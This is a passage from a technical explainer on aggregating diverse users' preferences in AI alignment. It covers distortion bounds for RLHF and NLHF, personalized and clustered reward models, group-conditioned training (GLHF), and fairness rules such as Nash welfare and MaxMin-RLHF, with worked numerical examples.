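Their proof uses three kinds of option. A small minority of users, with a share of 10/(10 + e^β), likes only b. The rest value c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0. (The proof sketch gives the minority's share as being of order e^β, which would exceed 100%. The appendix has the correct order, e^(−β).) At β = 10, the numbers are:

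| Share of users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.09995 | 0.00045 | 0.99955 |

In direct comparison, users pick a over b 73% of the time. Both options nearly always lose to c, but b wins 0.050% of its comparisons with c, because of the minority, while a wins 0.035%. The sigmoid is almost flat at such low win rates, so a's advantage of 0.1 with nearly everyone barely raises its win rate against c. If the developer draws c more than about 3,100 times as often as a or b, the small difference in win rates against c outweighs the direct comparisons, and the pooled fit scores b above a.

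Without a KL limit, the mistake would be harmless because the policy would choose c, which is best. But suppose the reference policy produces a and b about equally often and c almost never. The KL limit then mostly restricts the policy to a and b. RLHF moves the policy to b, which makes average utility up to 220 times lower than it would be with a. In the same situation, NLHF lowers average utility by at most a factor of 5, because its policy must not lose to a competing policy that produces a.

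The loss is large only if the reference policy's probability of producing c is extremely small. Suppose that probability is one in a million and the KL limit is 1, as in the full proof. RLHF can still raise c's probability to about 9%. Because nearly every user values c at 1, this is enough to raise average utility far above what a or b would provide, and the loss is less than a factor of 1.5. For RLHF to lose a factor of 100 in this example, the reference probability of c would have to be around 10^(−246).

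The loss has no limit at all when the developer draws pairs in a correlated way. For this case, Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of options for three equally large groups of users. All groups value the first option at 1/3. Each later option takes everything away from the group that gained most from its predecessor and gives the other two groups a little more. The first four options at β = 5 are:

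| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Win rate against previous option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| Second | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 51% |
| Third | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52% |
| Fourth | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55% |

Two of the three groups prefer each option in the chain to the one before it, but average utility falls along the chain. If the developer almost always compares neighbouring options, the fitted scores rise along the chain, and RLHF chooses the last option. A long enough chain brings average utility arbitrarily close to zero. A developer who tests each new version of an answer only against the current best one collects this kind of data, although average utility would keep falling only if real users disagreed in a particular way. NLHF's guarantee still holds if there are enough of the rare comparisons between distant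 options to estimate their win rates.

### When the compared options match the reference policy

The exponential loss depends on a difference between the reference policy and μ, the distribution of the compared options. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this for RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the learned scores can be. It refines the earlier paper more than it contradicts it, and the two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab.

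Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an option's probability under μ and its probability under the reference policy. Oko and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the distortion for several ranges of penalty strength. In a range they describe as representative, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. If μ equals the reference policy, the distortion is at most of order β. RLHF is optimal up to a constant factor in that case, because no method can do better than order β with one comparison per user.

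Because B is a logarithm, a large mismatch can have a modest effect. If the developer draws some option a thousand times as often as the reference policy does, B is about 7, and for a factor of a million it is about 14. In the example with β = 10, a one-in-a-million probability did little damage, while a hundredfold loss required a B of more than 500. The researchers' plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and that disagreement between users alone does not usually make RLHF break down.

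The conclusion about mismatched data calls for some caution when the options are long texts, because small differences between two models multiply with each word. Suppose another model wrote the answers in the comparisons and gave each word of one answer 1.5 times the probability that the reference policy gives it. Over 200 words, the natural logarithm of the probability ratio is 81. This may exaggerate the practical problem, since the theory counts different wordings of the same answer as separate options. Still, a preference dataset written by other models could have a large B even if its answers look ordinary. Drawing both answers in each pair from the reference policy avoids this problem.

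The table brings the worst-case results together. DPO has the same bounds as plain RLHF.

| Method | Conditions | Distortion | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | One comparison per user, many options | At least D(β) | At least 2.53 |
| NLHF | With or without a KL limit | At most D(β) | At most 2.53 |
| RLHF | No KL limit, independent draws | At most D(β)², approaching at least β | 3.48 to 6.42 |
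| RLHF | KL limit, large mismatch | Can grow exponentially in β | – |
| RLHF | Correlated pairs | Unbounded | – |
| RLHF with clipping | Compared options match the reference policy | At most order β | Depends on the constant |

NLHF still has an advantage in theory. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for Borda applies even when μ equals the reference policy, so with sharp choices the worst case for plain RLHF is at least about twice as bad as for NLHF. They leave open how much worse it can get. Oko and colleagues show that with clipping the gap stays within a constant factor, which justifies NLHF's heavier training much less than an exponential gap would. A developer who can collect comparisons of the reference policy's own answers may do better to put the effort into that instead. The case for NLHF is stronger for a developer who has to reuse old comparisons from other sources.

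### Why the zero point matters

Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on what counts as zero utility. Choices depend only on differences in utility, so the same choices can correspond to different ratios. For instance, replacing each driver's utility u with 0.5 + 0.5u and doubling β from 4 to 8 would leave every choice probability unchanged. But the ratio between the back roads and the motorway would fall from 1.19 to 1.06, and NLHF's bound would rise from 2.07 to 4.00. A statement such as "users get at least 40% of the best average utility" therefore has a clear meaning only if zero utility has one, for example the value of an answer that is no use at all.

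The scale also has to be comparable across users. In the population where every comparison was a coin flip, the minority cared 25 times as much about its favourite as the majority did about any option. Many classical results exclude such differences by rescaling every user's utilities to the same range. Gölz and colleagues allow them, which makes their upper bounds more general but means their lower bound relies on users whose stakes differ enormously. If all users had equal stakes, option a would be a poor choice in that example, because 91% of users prefer any other option to it.

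### Users who differ in consistency

The assumption of a common β matters because people who answer more decisively gain influence, whether they have more at stake or are just more careful. If half of users prefer x by 0.5 and the other half prefer y by 0.5, the two options have equal average utility. But with β = 2 in the first group and β = 10 in the second, y wins 63% of comparisons.

The proof for NLHF can accommodate such differences at a cost. If every user's β lies between β_min and β_max, the same two straight lines give a distortion of at most

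β_max / (4(σ(β_min) − ½)).

With β values from 2 to 10, the bound is 6.6, compared with 5.0 if everyone had β = 10. The bound becomes infinite as β_min approaches zero. Users who answer at random reveal nothing about what they want, so a policy might not reflect their preferences at all.

### Worst cases and actual populations

A method with a better worst case can give a particular population lower average utility. In the 60/40 example, suppose that β = 20. The 60% value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the other 40% value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. A beats B in 53% of comparisons and C in 60%, so NLHF without a penalty chooses A, with an average utility of 0.60. If all pairs are equally common, the pooled fit chooses B, with an average of 0.94. A developer can't determine from the guarantees which of these methods is better for a given group of users, and needs at least a sample of users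 whose utilities can be estimated from many answers.

The bounds also leave out any loss from generalizing badly from one prompt to another, which Gölz and colleagues name as an open question.

### What an average conceals

Even a distortion of 1 would not show who gains and who loses. Gölz and colleagues describe high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a divided population. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much utility the system gives each user compared with a coin flip. For a choice between two options, they subtract one half from the system's probability of choosing the first option, then multiply the result by the user's utility for the first option minus their utility for the second. They then average over the choices the system will face in use.

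If the assistant always takes the back roads, each quiet driver gains 0.5 by this measure and each commuter loses 0.25. The population's average gain is 0.05. A policy under which every driver gained 0.05 would have the same average, but commuters would have much less reason to complain. The measure also doesn't depend on the zero point of utility, because it uses only differences.

To calculate these gains and losses, a developer must estimate each user's preferences, or at least each group's. Brodkey and colleagues bound the loss within each group, which requires group labels but not a separate estimate for each person.

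## Estimating many users' preferences from little data each

When most users supply only a few comparisons, there is too little data to estimate each user's preferences separately, but pooling everyone's answers mixes the preferences of people who disagree.

### Between pooling and fitting alone

Suppose half of all users pick option x over option y 60% of the time, and the other half pick it 40% of the time. The developer wants to estimate each user's probability of picking x. An estimate from that user's n answers is right on average, but chance variation, or variance, gives it a typical error of √(0.24/n). Pooling all users' answers gives an estimate of 50% that hardly varies, but it has a bias of ten percentage points for every user, however many answers the developer collects.

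The developer can also average the two estimates. The best weight for the user's own answers is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.24/n), where 0.01 is the squared bias and 0.24 = 0.6 × 0.4 is the variance of one answer. The table gives typical errors in percentage points. The last column gives the errors from pooling each user with 99 others of the same type.

| Answers per user | Fitted alone | Everyone pooled | Weighted average | Own type pooled |
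|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 8.9 | 2 |
| 24 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 1 |
| 96 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging beats both extremes, but knowing the users' types would help far more. Most methods therefore look for something that users have in common.

### Shared features, individual weights

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, assume that users respond to the same few features of an option and differ only in how much each feature matters to them. Drivers might all notice how fast and how calm a route is, with commuters caring about the first and quiet drivers about the second. A pretrained model describes option x by d numbers, φ(x). A function ψ, the same for all users, condenses them to k numbers, where k is much smaller than d. The reward of user i is then

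r_i(x) = θ_i · ψ(φ(x)),

where θ_i is that user's list of k weights. The developer fits ψ and all the weights together, using every user's labelled comparisons. With d = 4,096, k = 8, a linear ψ and 1,000 users, the model has about 41,000 parameters. Giving each user a separate weight on all 4,096 numbers would take 4.1 million.

Suppose each of N users supplies n comparisons. Park and colleagues compare the policy learned for user i with a target policy, such as the best one for that user. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in expected reward is at most

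C · √( A·k·log 𝒩/(N n) + B·(k + log(N/δ))/n ),

apart from a small regularization term. C measures how well the compared options cover what the target policy would do, 𝒩 measures how many distinguishable reward models are possible, and A and B depend on how sharply users choose.

For a linear ψ, log 𝒩 grows roughly in proportion to dk + Nk. Without constants and logarithms, the expression under the root becomes dk²/(Nn) + k²/n + k/n. The first term comes from learning the shared features, and it shrinks as users join. The other two come from learning one user's weights, and only that user's answers can reduce them. Park and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the worst-case error below order √(k/n), so halving a user's error eventually takes four times as many comparisons from that user. Their upper bound for linear features is larger than this limit by a factor of √k.

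The constants are also large. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, A is about 8,000 at β = 2 and ten million at β = 4. (Park and colleagues give the same formula for two quantities that are reciprocals by their own definitions, which hides this factor.) The bound therefore shows how errors scale but is not a guide to how many comparisons to buy.

### Why users have to differ

The bound requires diverse users. For every unit vector v in the k-dimensional feature space, the sum of (θ_i · v)² over all users must be at least a constant times N/k. Enough drivers must care about each feature, and each combination of features, for their answers to reveal it. If one driver in 10,000 tows a caravan and wants to avoid steep hills, that driver's few answers have almost no influence on ψ, so the learned features may leave out steepness, and fitting new weights for that driver can't restore it.

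Without the diversity assumption and its accompanying technical conditions, Park and colleagues can still bound the average user's shortfall by order √(log 𝒩/(Nn)), which improves as users join. The bound for any particular user is only of order √(log 𝒩/n). With linear features, this gets worse as N grows, because 𝒩 grows too. A model can fit nearly everyone well while most of its error comes from a few unusual users. Every user's shortfall still goes to zero as each user provides more comparisons.

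Park and colleagues tested the approach on summaries of Reddit posts, using the five annotators who had labelled the most pairs. Reward models with individual weights predicted these annotators' choices better than a single reward model, as long as training also adjusted the upper layers of the language model that supplied the features. Training only a final layer for each annotator worked less well. But each annotator supplied 5,373 training comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how the method performs when users give only a handful.

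### More comparisons or more raters

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also represents each person's reward as a weighted combination of shared features. It gives an error bound that depends separately on the number of comparisons and on the number of people who made them.

The number of raters matters separately from the number of comparisons. Suppose the developer in the first example wants to estimate the population's average probability of picking x. With T comparisons spread evenly over N raters, the squared error is about 0.01/N + 0.24/T. If ten raters supply 10,000 comparisons, the typical error is 3.2 percentage points, and more answers from the same ten people hardly reduce it. If 1,000 raters supply the same number of comparisons, the error is 0.6 points. Estimating the shared features presents the same difficulty, because ten raters may not include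 anyone who cares about steep hills.

A fixed budget therefore requires a compromise between collecting a few comparisons from each of many raters, which is best for learning what people in general care about, and collecting many from a particular person, which is necessary for learning that person's weights. The developer can learn the features from many raters, then ask further questions only of people who will use the system. In the paper's experiments with language models, the method's advantage over a single reward grew with the number of raters and how much they disagreed. The method can also adapt to people whose preferences are absent from the training data, but only as far as some combination of the learned features describes those preferences.

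### Sorting users into hidden types

If users fall into a few types, the developer can learn one utility function per type. But the developer doesn't know in advance which type each user belongs to, and assigning users to types requires the utility functions, which are themselves estimated from those assignments. Expectation–maximization addresses this by alternating between assigning users and estimating utility functions. Let q_j be the estimated share of type j and u_j its estimated utility function.

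1. For each user, compute the probability of belonging to type j. It is proportional to q_j times the product of σ(β(u_j(x⁺) − u_j(x⁻))) over that user's comparisons.
2. Set each q_j to the average of these probabilities over users, and refit each u_j to all the comparisons, weighting each user's answers by the probability that the user is of type j.
3. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

If each refit is exact, no round makes the observed choices less likely under the model. But the process can stop at a poor solution, so developers usually run it from several starting points. Chidambaram and colleagues tested a version of DPO that infers hidden types this way.

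Types with very different preferences are easy to separate. Commuters pick the motorway 88% of the time and quiet drivers 2% of the time, so a driver who picks the motorway once is a commuter with 99% probability. A driver who picks the back roads twice is a commuter with 2% probability. The users who pick x 60% or 40% of the time are harder to separate. Assigning each to the more likely type misclassifies 40% of them after one answer, 32% after five and 15% after 25.

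A wrong assignment gives the user another type's policy. With five answers each, even a developer who knew both types' true probabilities and assigned every user to a type would have a typical error of 11 percentage points, slightly worse than the ten points from pooling. Wrong assignments also distort the estimates. If the developer puts users with at least three answers for x in one group and the rest in the other, the groups' shares for x are 70% and 30%, because the sorting treats chance variation in answers as a difference in preference. Adding users does not correct this. Expectation–maximization can recover 60% and 40% from the same data because it accounts for the uncertainty in each assignment. With only one or two answers per user, however, no method could recover both probabilities and the types' shares from this pair of options.

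Choosing the number of types also involves a tradeoff between bias and variance. Developers commonly hold back some of each user's answers and choose the number of types that best predicts those answers, but the differences in prediction can be small. In the example, when the model is fit to four answers per user, using the correct two types instead of one lowers the average loss on the held-back fifth answer only from 0.693 to 0.690. The developer would need nearly 3,000 users to detect this difference reliably.

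For language models, Park and colleagues propose a simpler method that assigns each user to exactly one of K policies. It first trains each policy on one randomly chosen user. In every later round, it draws K users at random, assigns each to the policy with the lowest DPO loss on that user's comparisons, and trains the policies a little further on their newly assigned users. After the last round, it assigns every user to a policy in the same way.

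The bound for clustering contains a variance term of order Kk/n, up to logarithms, and a bias term that measures how badly each user's data match those of the assigned cluster. Using more clusters raises the variance term and lowers the bias term. Both terms appear under a fourth root, so halving the variance part of the error takes sixteen times as many comparisons per user, compared with four times as many for individual weights. Adding users doesn't reduce the variance term. Park and colleagues attribute the slow rate partly to their proof, which has to hold for every possible assignment. But the example with 70% and 30% shows that assigning users outright can leave some error however many users there are.

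### Pooling only with users who are demonstrably similar

Theories of clustering often assume that each user's comparisons cover every relevant feature, but stored data may not. If a driver has only compared equally calm routes, the answers don't show how much calm matters to that driver. Two drivers who value calm differently may then look alike only because neither was asked to compare a calm route with a less calm one.

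Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, drop the coverage assumption. They model each user's utility as a linear function of an option's features, with d weights. For each user, their method computes an information matrix, the sum of zzᵀ over the user's comparisons plus a small constant on the diagonal, where z is the difference between the two options' features. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue, m, measures the information in the direction where the user's data are thinnest. The uncertainty about the user's weights is proportional to √(d/m), up to logarithmic factors. The method links two users if the distance between their estimated weights, plus a multiple of both uncertainties, is below a threshold g. It then fits the test user's weights to the answers of that user and everyone directly linked to them.

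The developer doesn't have to choose a number of types. The resulting policy's shortfall is at most of order

√d · (1 + g√W)/√m,

where m now refers to the pooled data and W is the number of comparisons from linked users whose true weights differ. The 1 represents noise and g√W represents bias. If a user alone has m = 20, the bound without √d is 0.22. Suppose that a threshold of 0.2 raises m to 500 and lets in 100 comparisons from unlike users. The bound falls to 0.13. If a threshold of 0.5 raises m to 2,000 but lets in 1,000 such comparisons, it rises to 0.38, so the user would be better off alone. A threshold no larger than the smallest true distance between types makes W zero with high probability. But the developer rarely knows that distance, and a strict threshold also excludes users who really are alike.

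The guarantee needs a lot of data from each user. With two features, 1,000 users and 95% confidence, the uncertainty formula requires more than 3,000 comparisons per user before the method can link any users, even at a threshold of 2, the largest possible distance between two users' weights. The theory therefore removes the need for balanced data but doesn't solve the problem of users with few answers. On simulated data and Reddit summaries, Liu and colleagues report that the method improves the shortfall by 61% over k-means clustering and by 80% over another standard clustering method.

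They also use the information matrix M to choose further questions. The next comparison is the one with the largest √(zᵀM⁻¹z), which favours differences that earlier questions covered least. If a driver's data contain 100 units of information about speed and four about calm, two routes that differ by one unit of speed score 0.1, while two that differ by one unit of calm score 0.5, so the assistant asks about calm. When the stored data are badly unbalanced, each chosen comparison can be worth up to d ordinary ones. In the experiments, using 500 chosen questions instead of 500 random ones improved the shortfall by 58%.

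### One policy for overlapping groups

When an app already has some facts about its users, it can group users by those facts instead of inferring types. These groups may overlap, since a driver can be a parent, a commuter and over 60. Training a separate policy for every combination leaves too little data for each one, because 20 groups can form over a million combinations.

Brodkey and colleagues call their method Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). It needs only one comparison per user, and keeps a policy and a weight for each group. A user receives a weighted average of the policies of the groups they belong to. Each comparison then leads to three calculations:

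1. If the user picks a over b, option a gets a score proportional to the current policy's probability of b, and b gets a negative score proportional to the policy's probability of a. A correction allows for how often the method asks about that pair.
2. Every group that contains the user gains weight if its policy has a positive average score, and loses weight if the average is negative.
3. Each of those groups also multiplies the probability of every option by e^(η · score), where η is its step size, and moves the result back inside the KL limit if necessary.

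Suppose a driver is both a parent and a commuter. The parents' policy gives the motorway, the ring road and the back roads probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and the commuters' policy gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. If the two groups have equal weight, the driver is served these routes with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. If the driver then picks the back roads over the motorway, and all pairs of routes are equally common, the back roads score +0.4 and the motorway −0.3. The parents' policy has an average score of +0.14 and the commuters' −0.14, so the parents' group gains influence over drivers who belong to both. With a step size of η = 0.5, the parents' probability for the back roads rises from 50% to 56%. Step sizes shrink as a group accumulates data, and the final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

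With probability at least 1 − δ, no fixed policy within the KL limit τ beats the learned one in any group by an average margin of more than

8√(RH/(Tp)) + 8RH/(Tp), where H = τ + log[K(1 + ½ log(T + 1))] + log(2K/δ).

T is the number of comparisons, K the number of groups and p the group's share of users. If the middle term of H is below 1, the bound uses 1 instead. The factor R depends on how the method chooses pairs. For m options, R is m(m − 1)/2 under passive sampling, which draws all pairs equally often. Under active sampling, one option comes from the current policy and the other is drawn uniformly from the rest. This reduces R by a factor of m/2, to m − 1, because fewer comparisons involve pairs of options that the policy would rarely serve.

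The table shows how many comparisons are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a margin of at most 0.1 (a 55–45 split) when there are ten options and no KL limit.

| Groups | Smallest group's share | Active sampling | Passive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7.5 million | 38 million |
| 1,000 | 10% | 13 million | 65 million |
| 10 | 1% | 76 million | 383 million |

The method can specify many groups with relatively few extra comparisons, but protecting small minorities takes far more data. Multiplying the number of groups by a hundred less than doubles the number of comparisons required, while a group one-tenth the size requires ten times as many comparisons overall.

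If users follow the Bradley–Terry model with a common β, the distortion bound D(β) from the previous section also holds for every group, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. It depends on the difference between the average utility members would get if each had their own favourite and the average utility they get from the group's best fixed policy. With unlimited data, the group's loss relative to that policy is at most D(β) − 1 times this difference. Quiet drivers all prefer the back roads, so the difference is zero and GLHF gives them their best policy. For all drivers together, the difference is 0.94 − 0.64 = 0.30, and at β = 4 the improved bound guarantees an average utility of only 0.32, hardly more than the 0.31 from the general bound.

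### Coffee ratings and synthetic readers

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees. They treated 3,369 respondents' ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per training respondent, who always chose the higher-rated coffee. The six groups were all respondents and five overlapping subsets based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Under the KL limit, a policy could serve any one coffee at most 73% of the time.

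In the second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The researchers combined its ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. The table shows distortion (lower is better) in the worst-off group, averaged over repeated runs and measured on ratings not used for training.

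| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The gain comes from the groups, since GLHF without them did about as well as NLHF. The gain persisted when choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with β = 4, where the coffee figure was 1.09 for GLHF with groups and 1.27 for NLHF. Active sampling helped little with so few options, lowering the coffee figure from 1.091 to 1.080.

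For coffee, serving all four coffees equally often protected the worst-off group better than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Training on the whole population raised average utility but left some groups worse off than no training. GLHF's advantage over the untrained policy was modest, at 1.08 against 1.12. When choices were noisy, with β of 1 or less, GLHF with passive sampling did slightly worse than the untrained policy. The untrained policy did badly on the sky question partly because two of the six answers were wrong. Brodkey and colleagues describe both studies as exploratory. They chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data, and deliberately included groups with unusual tastes, so the results show what conditioning can achieve when a developer knows which groups matter.

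### When each user can have a separate outcome

Sending commuters by motorway and quiet drivers by back roads gives an average utility of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, compared with 0.64 for the best single route. The conflict disappears because each group gets the route it prefers. But the assistant must recognize the driver's type when it proposes the route. If it mistakes a fifth of each group for the other, the average falls to 0.80, and at an error rate of about 43% it is no better than the best single route. Mistakes hurt quiet drivers more, since their utility falls from 1 to 0 on the motorway, while a commuter's falls from 0.9 to 0.4 on the back roads.

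If the facts an app knows about its users are unrelated to their preferences, conditioning on those facts can't help. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is then the same as for a single policy for everybody, even if the method chooses its questions adaptively.

Conditioning also assumes that one user's outcome doesn't affect other people. If the assistant sends every driver who prefers quiet roads along the back roads, those roads may become busy, which also affects residents who never use the app. A hospital may need one triage protocol for all its doctors. When a commuter shares a car with a carsick child, the car can take only one route, even if the assistant knows exactly what each of them wants.

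## Combining users under an explicit fairness rule

When several people share one outcome, the developer needs a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

### What comparisons leave open

A Bradley–Terry user's choices depend only on β(u(x) − u(y)), so the developer cannot use them to recover the level of the user's utilities or β.

Suppose a commuter picks the motorway 88% of the time and a quiet driver picks the back roads 98% of the time. Then β times the utility gap is about 2 for the commuter and about 4 for the quiet driver.

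| Commuter's β | Quiet driver's β | Commuter's gain from the motorway | Quiet driver's loss | Higher total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | Back roads |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Motorway |

Both rows predict the same choices, so the developer cannot learn which total is right by collecting more comparisons between these routes and has to fix the scale by assumption. Aouad and colleagues assume that every user's choices contain the same amount of random noise, and they set the utility of one reference option to zero for every user. Another convention rescales each user's utilities to run from 0 to 1, which produces a tie in this example.

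### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, that society does the same, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is.

The last premise means that society's utility depends only on the list of people's utilities. A coin flip between two outcomes gives each person the average of their two utilities and society the average of its two. The function from people's utilities to society's must therefore preserve averages, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant. If society also prefers whatever everyone prefers, the weights can be nonnegative. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them to treat people equally still requires comparable units of utility.

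Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society's preferences follow expected utility. If two equally ill patients need the only hospital bed, society may be indifferent about who gets it. Expected utility then requires society to be indifferent between giving the bed to the first patient outright and flipping a coin, though many people think the coin flip is fairer.

Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify average utility as a target. The theorem's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, but a Bradley–Terry fit infers utilities from how consistently people choose between options whose outcomes are certain. A developer who applies the theorem to preference learning must also assume that the two scales agree.

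### Four rules, four choices

Suppose the scale is settled and three equally important users have these utilities for four options.

| Option | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.090 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.144 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.128 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.100 | 0.4 |

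The sum is highest for A, which leaves user 3 with almost nothing. The product, called Nash welfare after John Nash's work on bargaining, is highest for B. It depends on proportional changes, so doubling one user's utility makes up for halving another's. Maximin ranks options only by the worst-off user's utility, so C and D tie. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on. It ranks D above C because D's second-lowest utility is 0.5 and C's is 0.4. Leximin also avoids waste that maximin allows. If user 1 got only 0.4 from C, C would rank lower under leximin but just as high as before under maximin.

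The rules need different information about users' utilities. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) recalls two classical results about a family of rules that includes the sum, the product and maximin. Only the sum gives the same answer when a constant is added to one user's utilities, and only the product gives the same answer when one user's utilities are multiplied by a positive factor. For example, adding 1 to every number in the table makes the product favour A, and multiplying user 3's utilities by ten makes maximin favour A.

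The product can therefore be used with comparison data even though each user's β is unknown. If every user compares the options with the same baseline, such as the service they have now, their choices reveal β times their gain over that baseline. Each user's β multiplies all of that user's gains equally, so it doesn't affect which option has the highest product. The rule works only if some option improves on the baseline for everyone, and the developer has to defend the choice of baseline.

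### Six axioms and a family of rules

Park and colleagues, whose methods for personal policies appeared in the previous section, also study a single policy for everyone. They estimate each user's reward and combine the rewards with rules that satisfy six axioms:

- Monotonicity: raising one user's utility, with the others unchanged, raises the group's score.
- Symmetry: the score doesn't depend on which user has which utility.
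- Continuity: a very small change in utilities has a very small effect on the score.
- Independence of unconcerned users: users who get the same utility from two options don't affect how the rule ranks them.
- The Pigou–Dalton principle: moving utility from a better-off user to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, never lowers the score.
- Translation independence: adding the same constant to everyone's utilities doesn't change the ranking.

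The resulting scores for N users are

S(u) = −(1/a) log( (1/N) Σ e^(−a·u_i) ), with a > 0,

together with the plain average, which S approaches as a falls to zero. As a grows, low utilities dominate and S approaches the minimum. Maximin itself breaks the independence axiom, because a user who gets 0.1 from every option can make all the options tie.

Park and colleagues also let users assign a probability to each answer instead of choosing one. They show that a corresponding way of combining these probabilities is equivalent to combining rewards, if users follow the Bradley–Terry model extended to more than two options.

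Zhong and colleagues use the version in which multiplying everyone's utilities by the same factor changes nothing. Its scores are the power means

W_α(u) = ( (1/N) Σ u_i^α )^(1/α), with α ≤ 1,

and the product takes the place of the formula at α = 0. On the table above, W_α favours A at α = 1, B at α = 0, C at α = −2 and D at α = −3. A developer can therefore choose how much priority the worst-off get by setting one number. But neither family tolerates a separate constant for each user, which is exactly what comparisons leave undetermined.

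### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, were among the first to put an explicit fairness rule into preference training. They begin with an impossibility result for single rewards. A group's alignment gap is the difference between the penalized reward it would get from its own best policy and what it gets from the policy trained on everyone's data. In the version first circulated, their theorem says that the gap for group u is at least a constant times

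Σ_k η_k · TV(p_u, p_k),

where η_k is group k's share of the feedback and the total variation distance TV measures how differently two groups choose.

This bound fails with three groups. Suppose three equally large groups pick x over y 50%, 90% and 10% of the time. The pooled win rate is 50%, so the single reward matches the first group's preferences exactly and that group's gap is zero, although the sum is positive. The proof requires the distance to an average of groups to be at least the average distance to each group, but it is at most that average distance.

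The underlying idea is correct, and the RLHF solution gives a simpler proof. If π_u is the best policy for group u, the gap for any policy π is exactly λ · D_KL(π ‖ π_u), which is zero only when π equals π_u. Groups whose rewards differ by more than a constant have different best policies, so no single policy can close every group's gap. This is true of both maximin and pooled policies, so a fairness rule can only determine how the loss is divided among groups.

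MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that maximizes

min_u E[r_u(x)] − λ · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The method first sorts users into groups and fits a reward to each group, using a version of expectation–maximization that assigns every user to one group. It then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and takes a training step that favours that group. Each reward r_u is learned from comparisons, so its level is arbitrary. Adding 1 to one group's reward changes no predicted choice, but it can change which group counts as worst off and therefore the trained policy.

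Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In the data, 80% of the simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. RLHF with a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when one group can gain only at another's expense.

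The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open model from 2023, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The researchers built three pairs of user groups with different preferences. The sorting step put every user in the right group after four rounds. For the first pair, a single reward model's accuracy on the second group's choices fell from 70% to 42% as that group's share of the users shrank from a half to one in eleven. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's.

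| Method and group ratio | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 33% for minorities is the relative rise from 45.1% to 60.0% in the first pair. But the users in the MaxMin-RLHF runs appear to have been evenly split, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. The average gains over that row are between 1.4 and 4.8 percentage points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. The smaller group's losses at 10:1 appear in all three pairs and are more convincing than maximin's advantage over balanced data.

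Later researchers have looked for more efficient ways to apply such rules. Zhong and colleagues cite two examples from 2025, a method by Xiong and Singh for optimizing rules other than the sum and work by Wang and others that combines policies already trained for different preferences.

### Learning each party's reward before combining them

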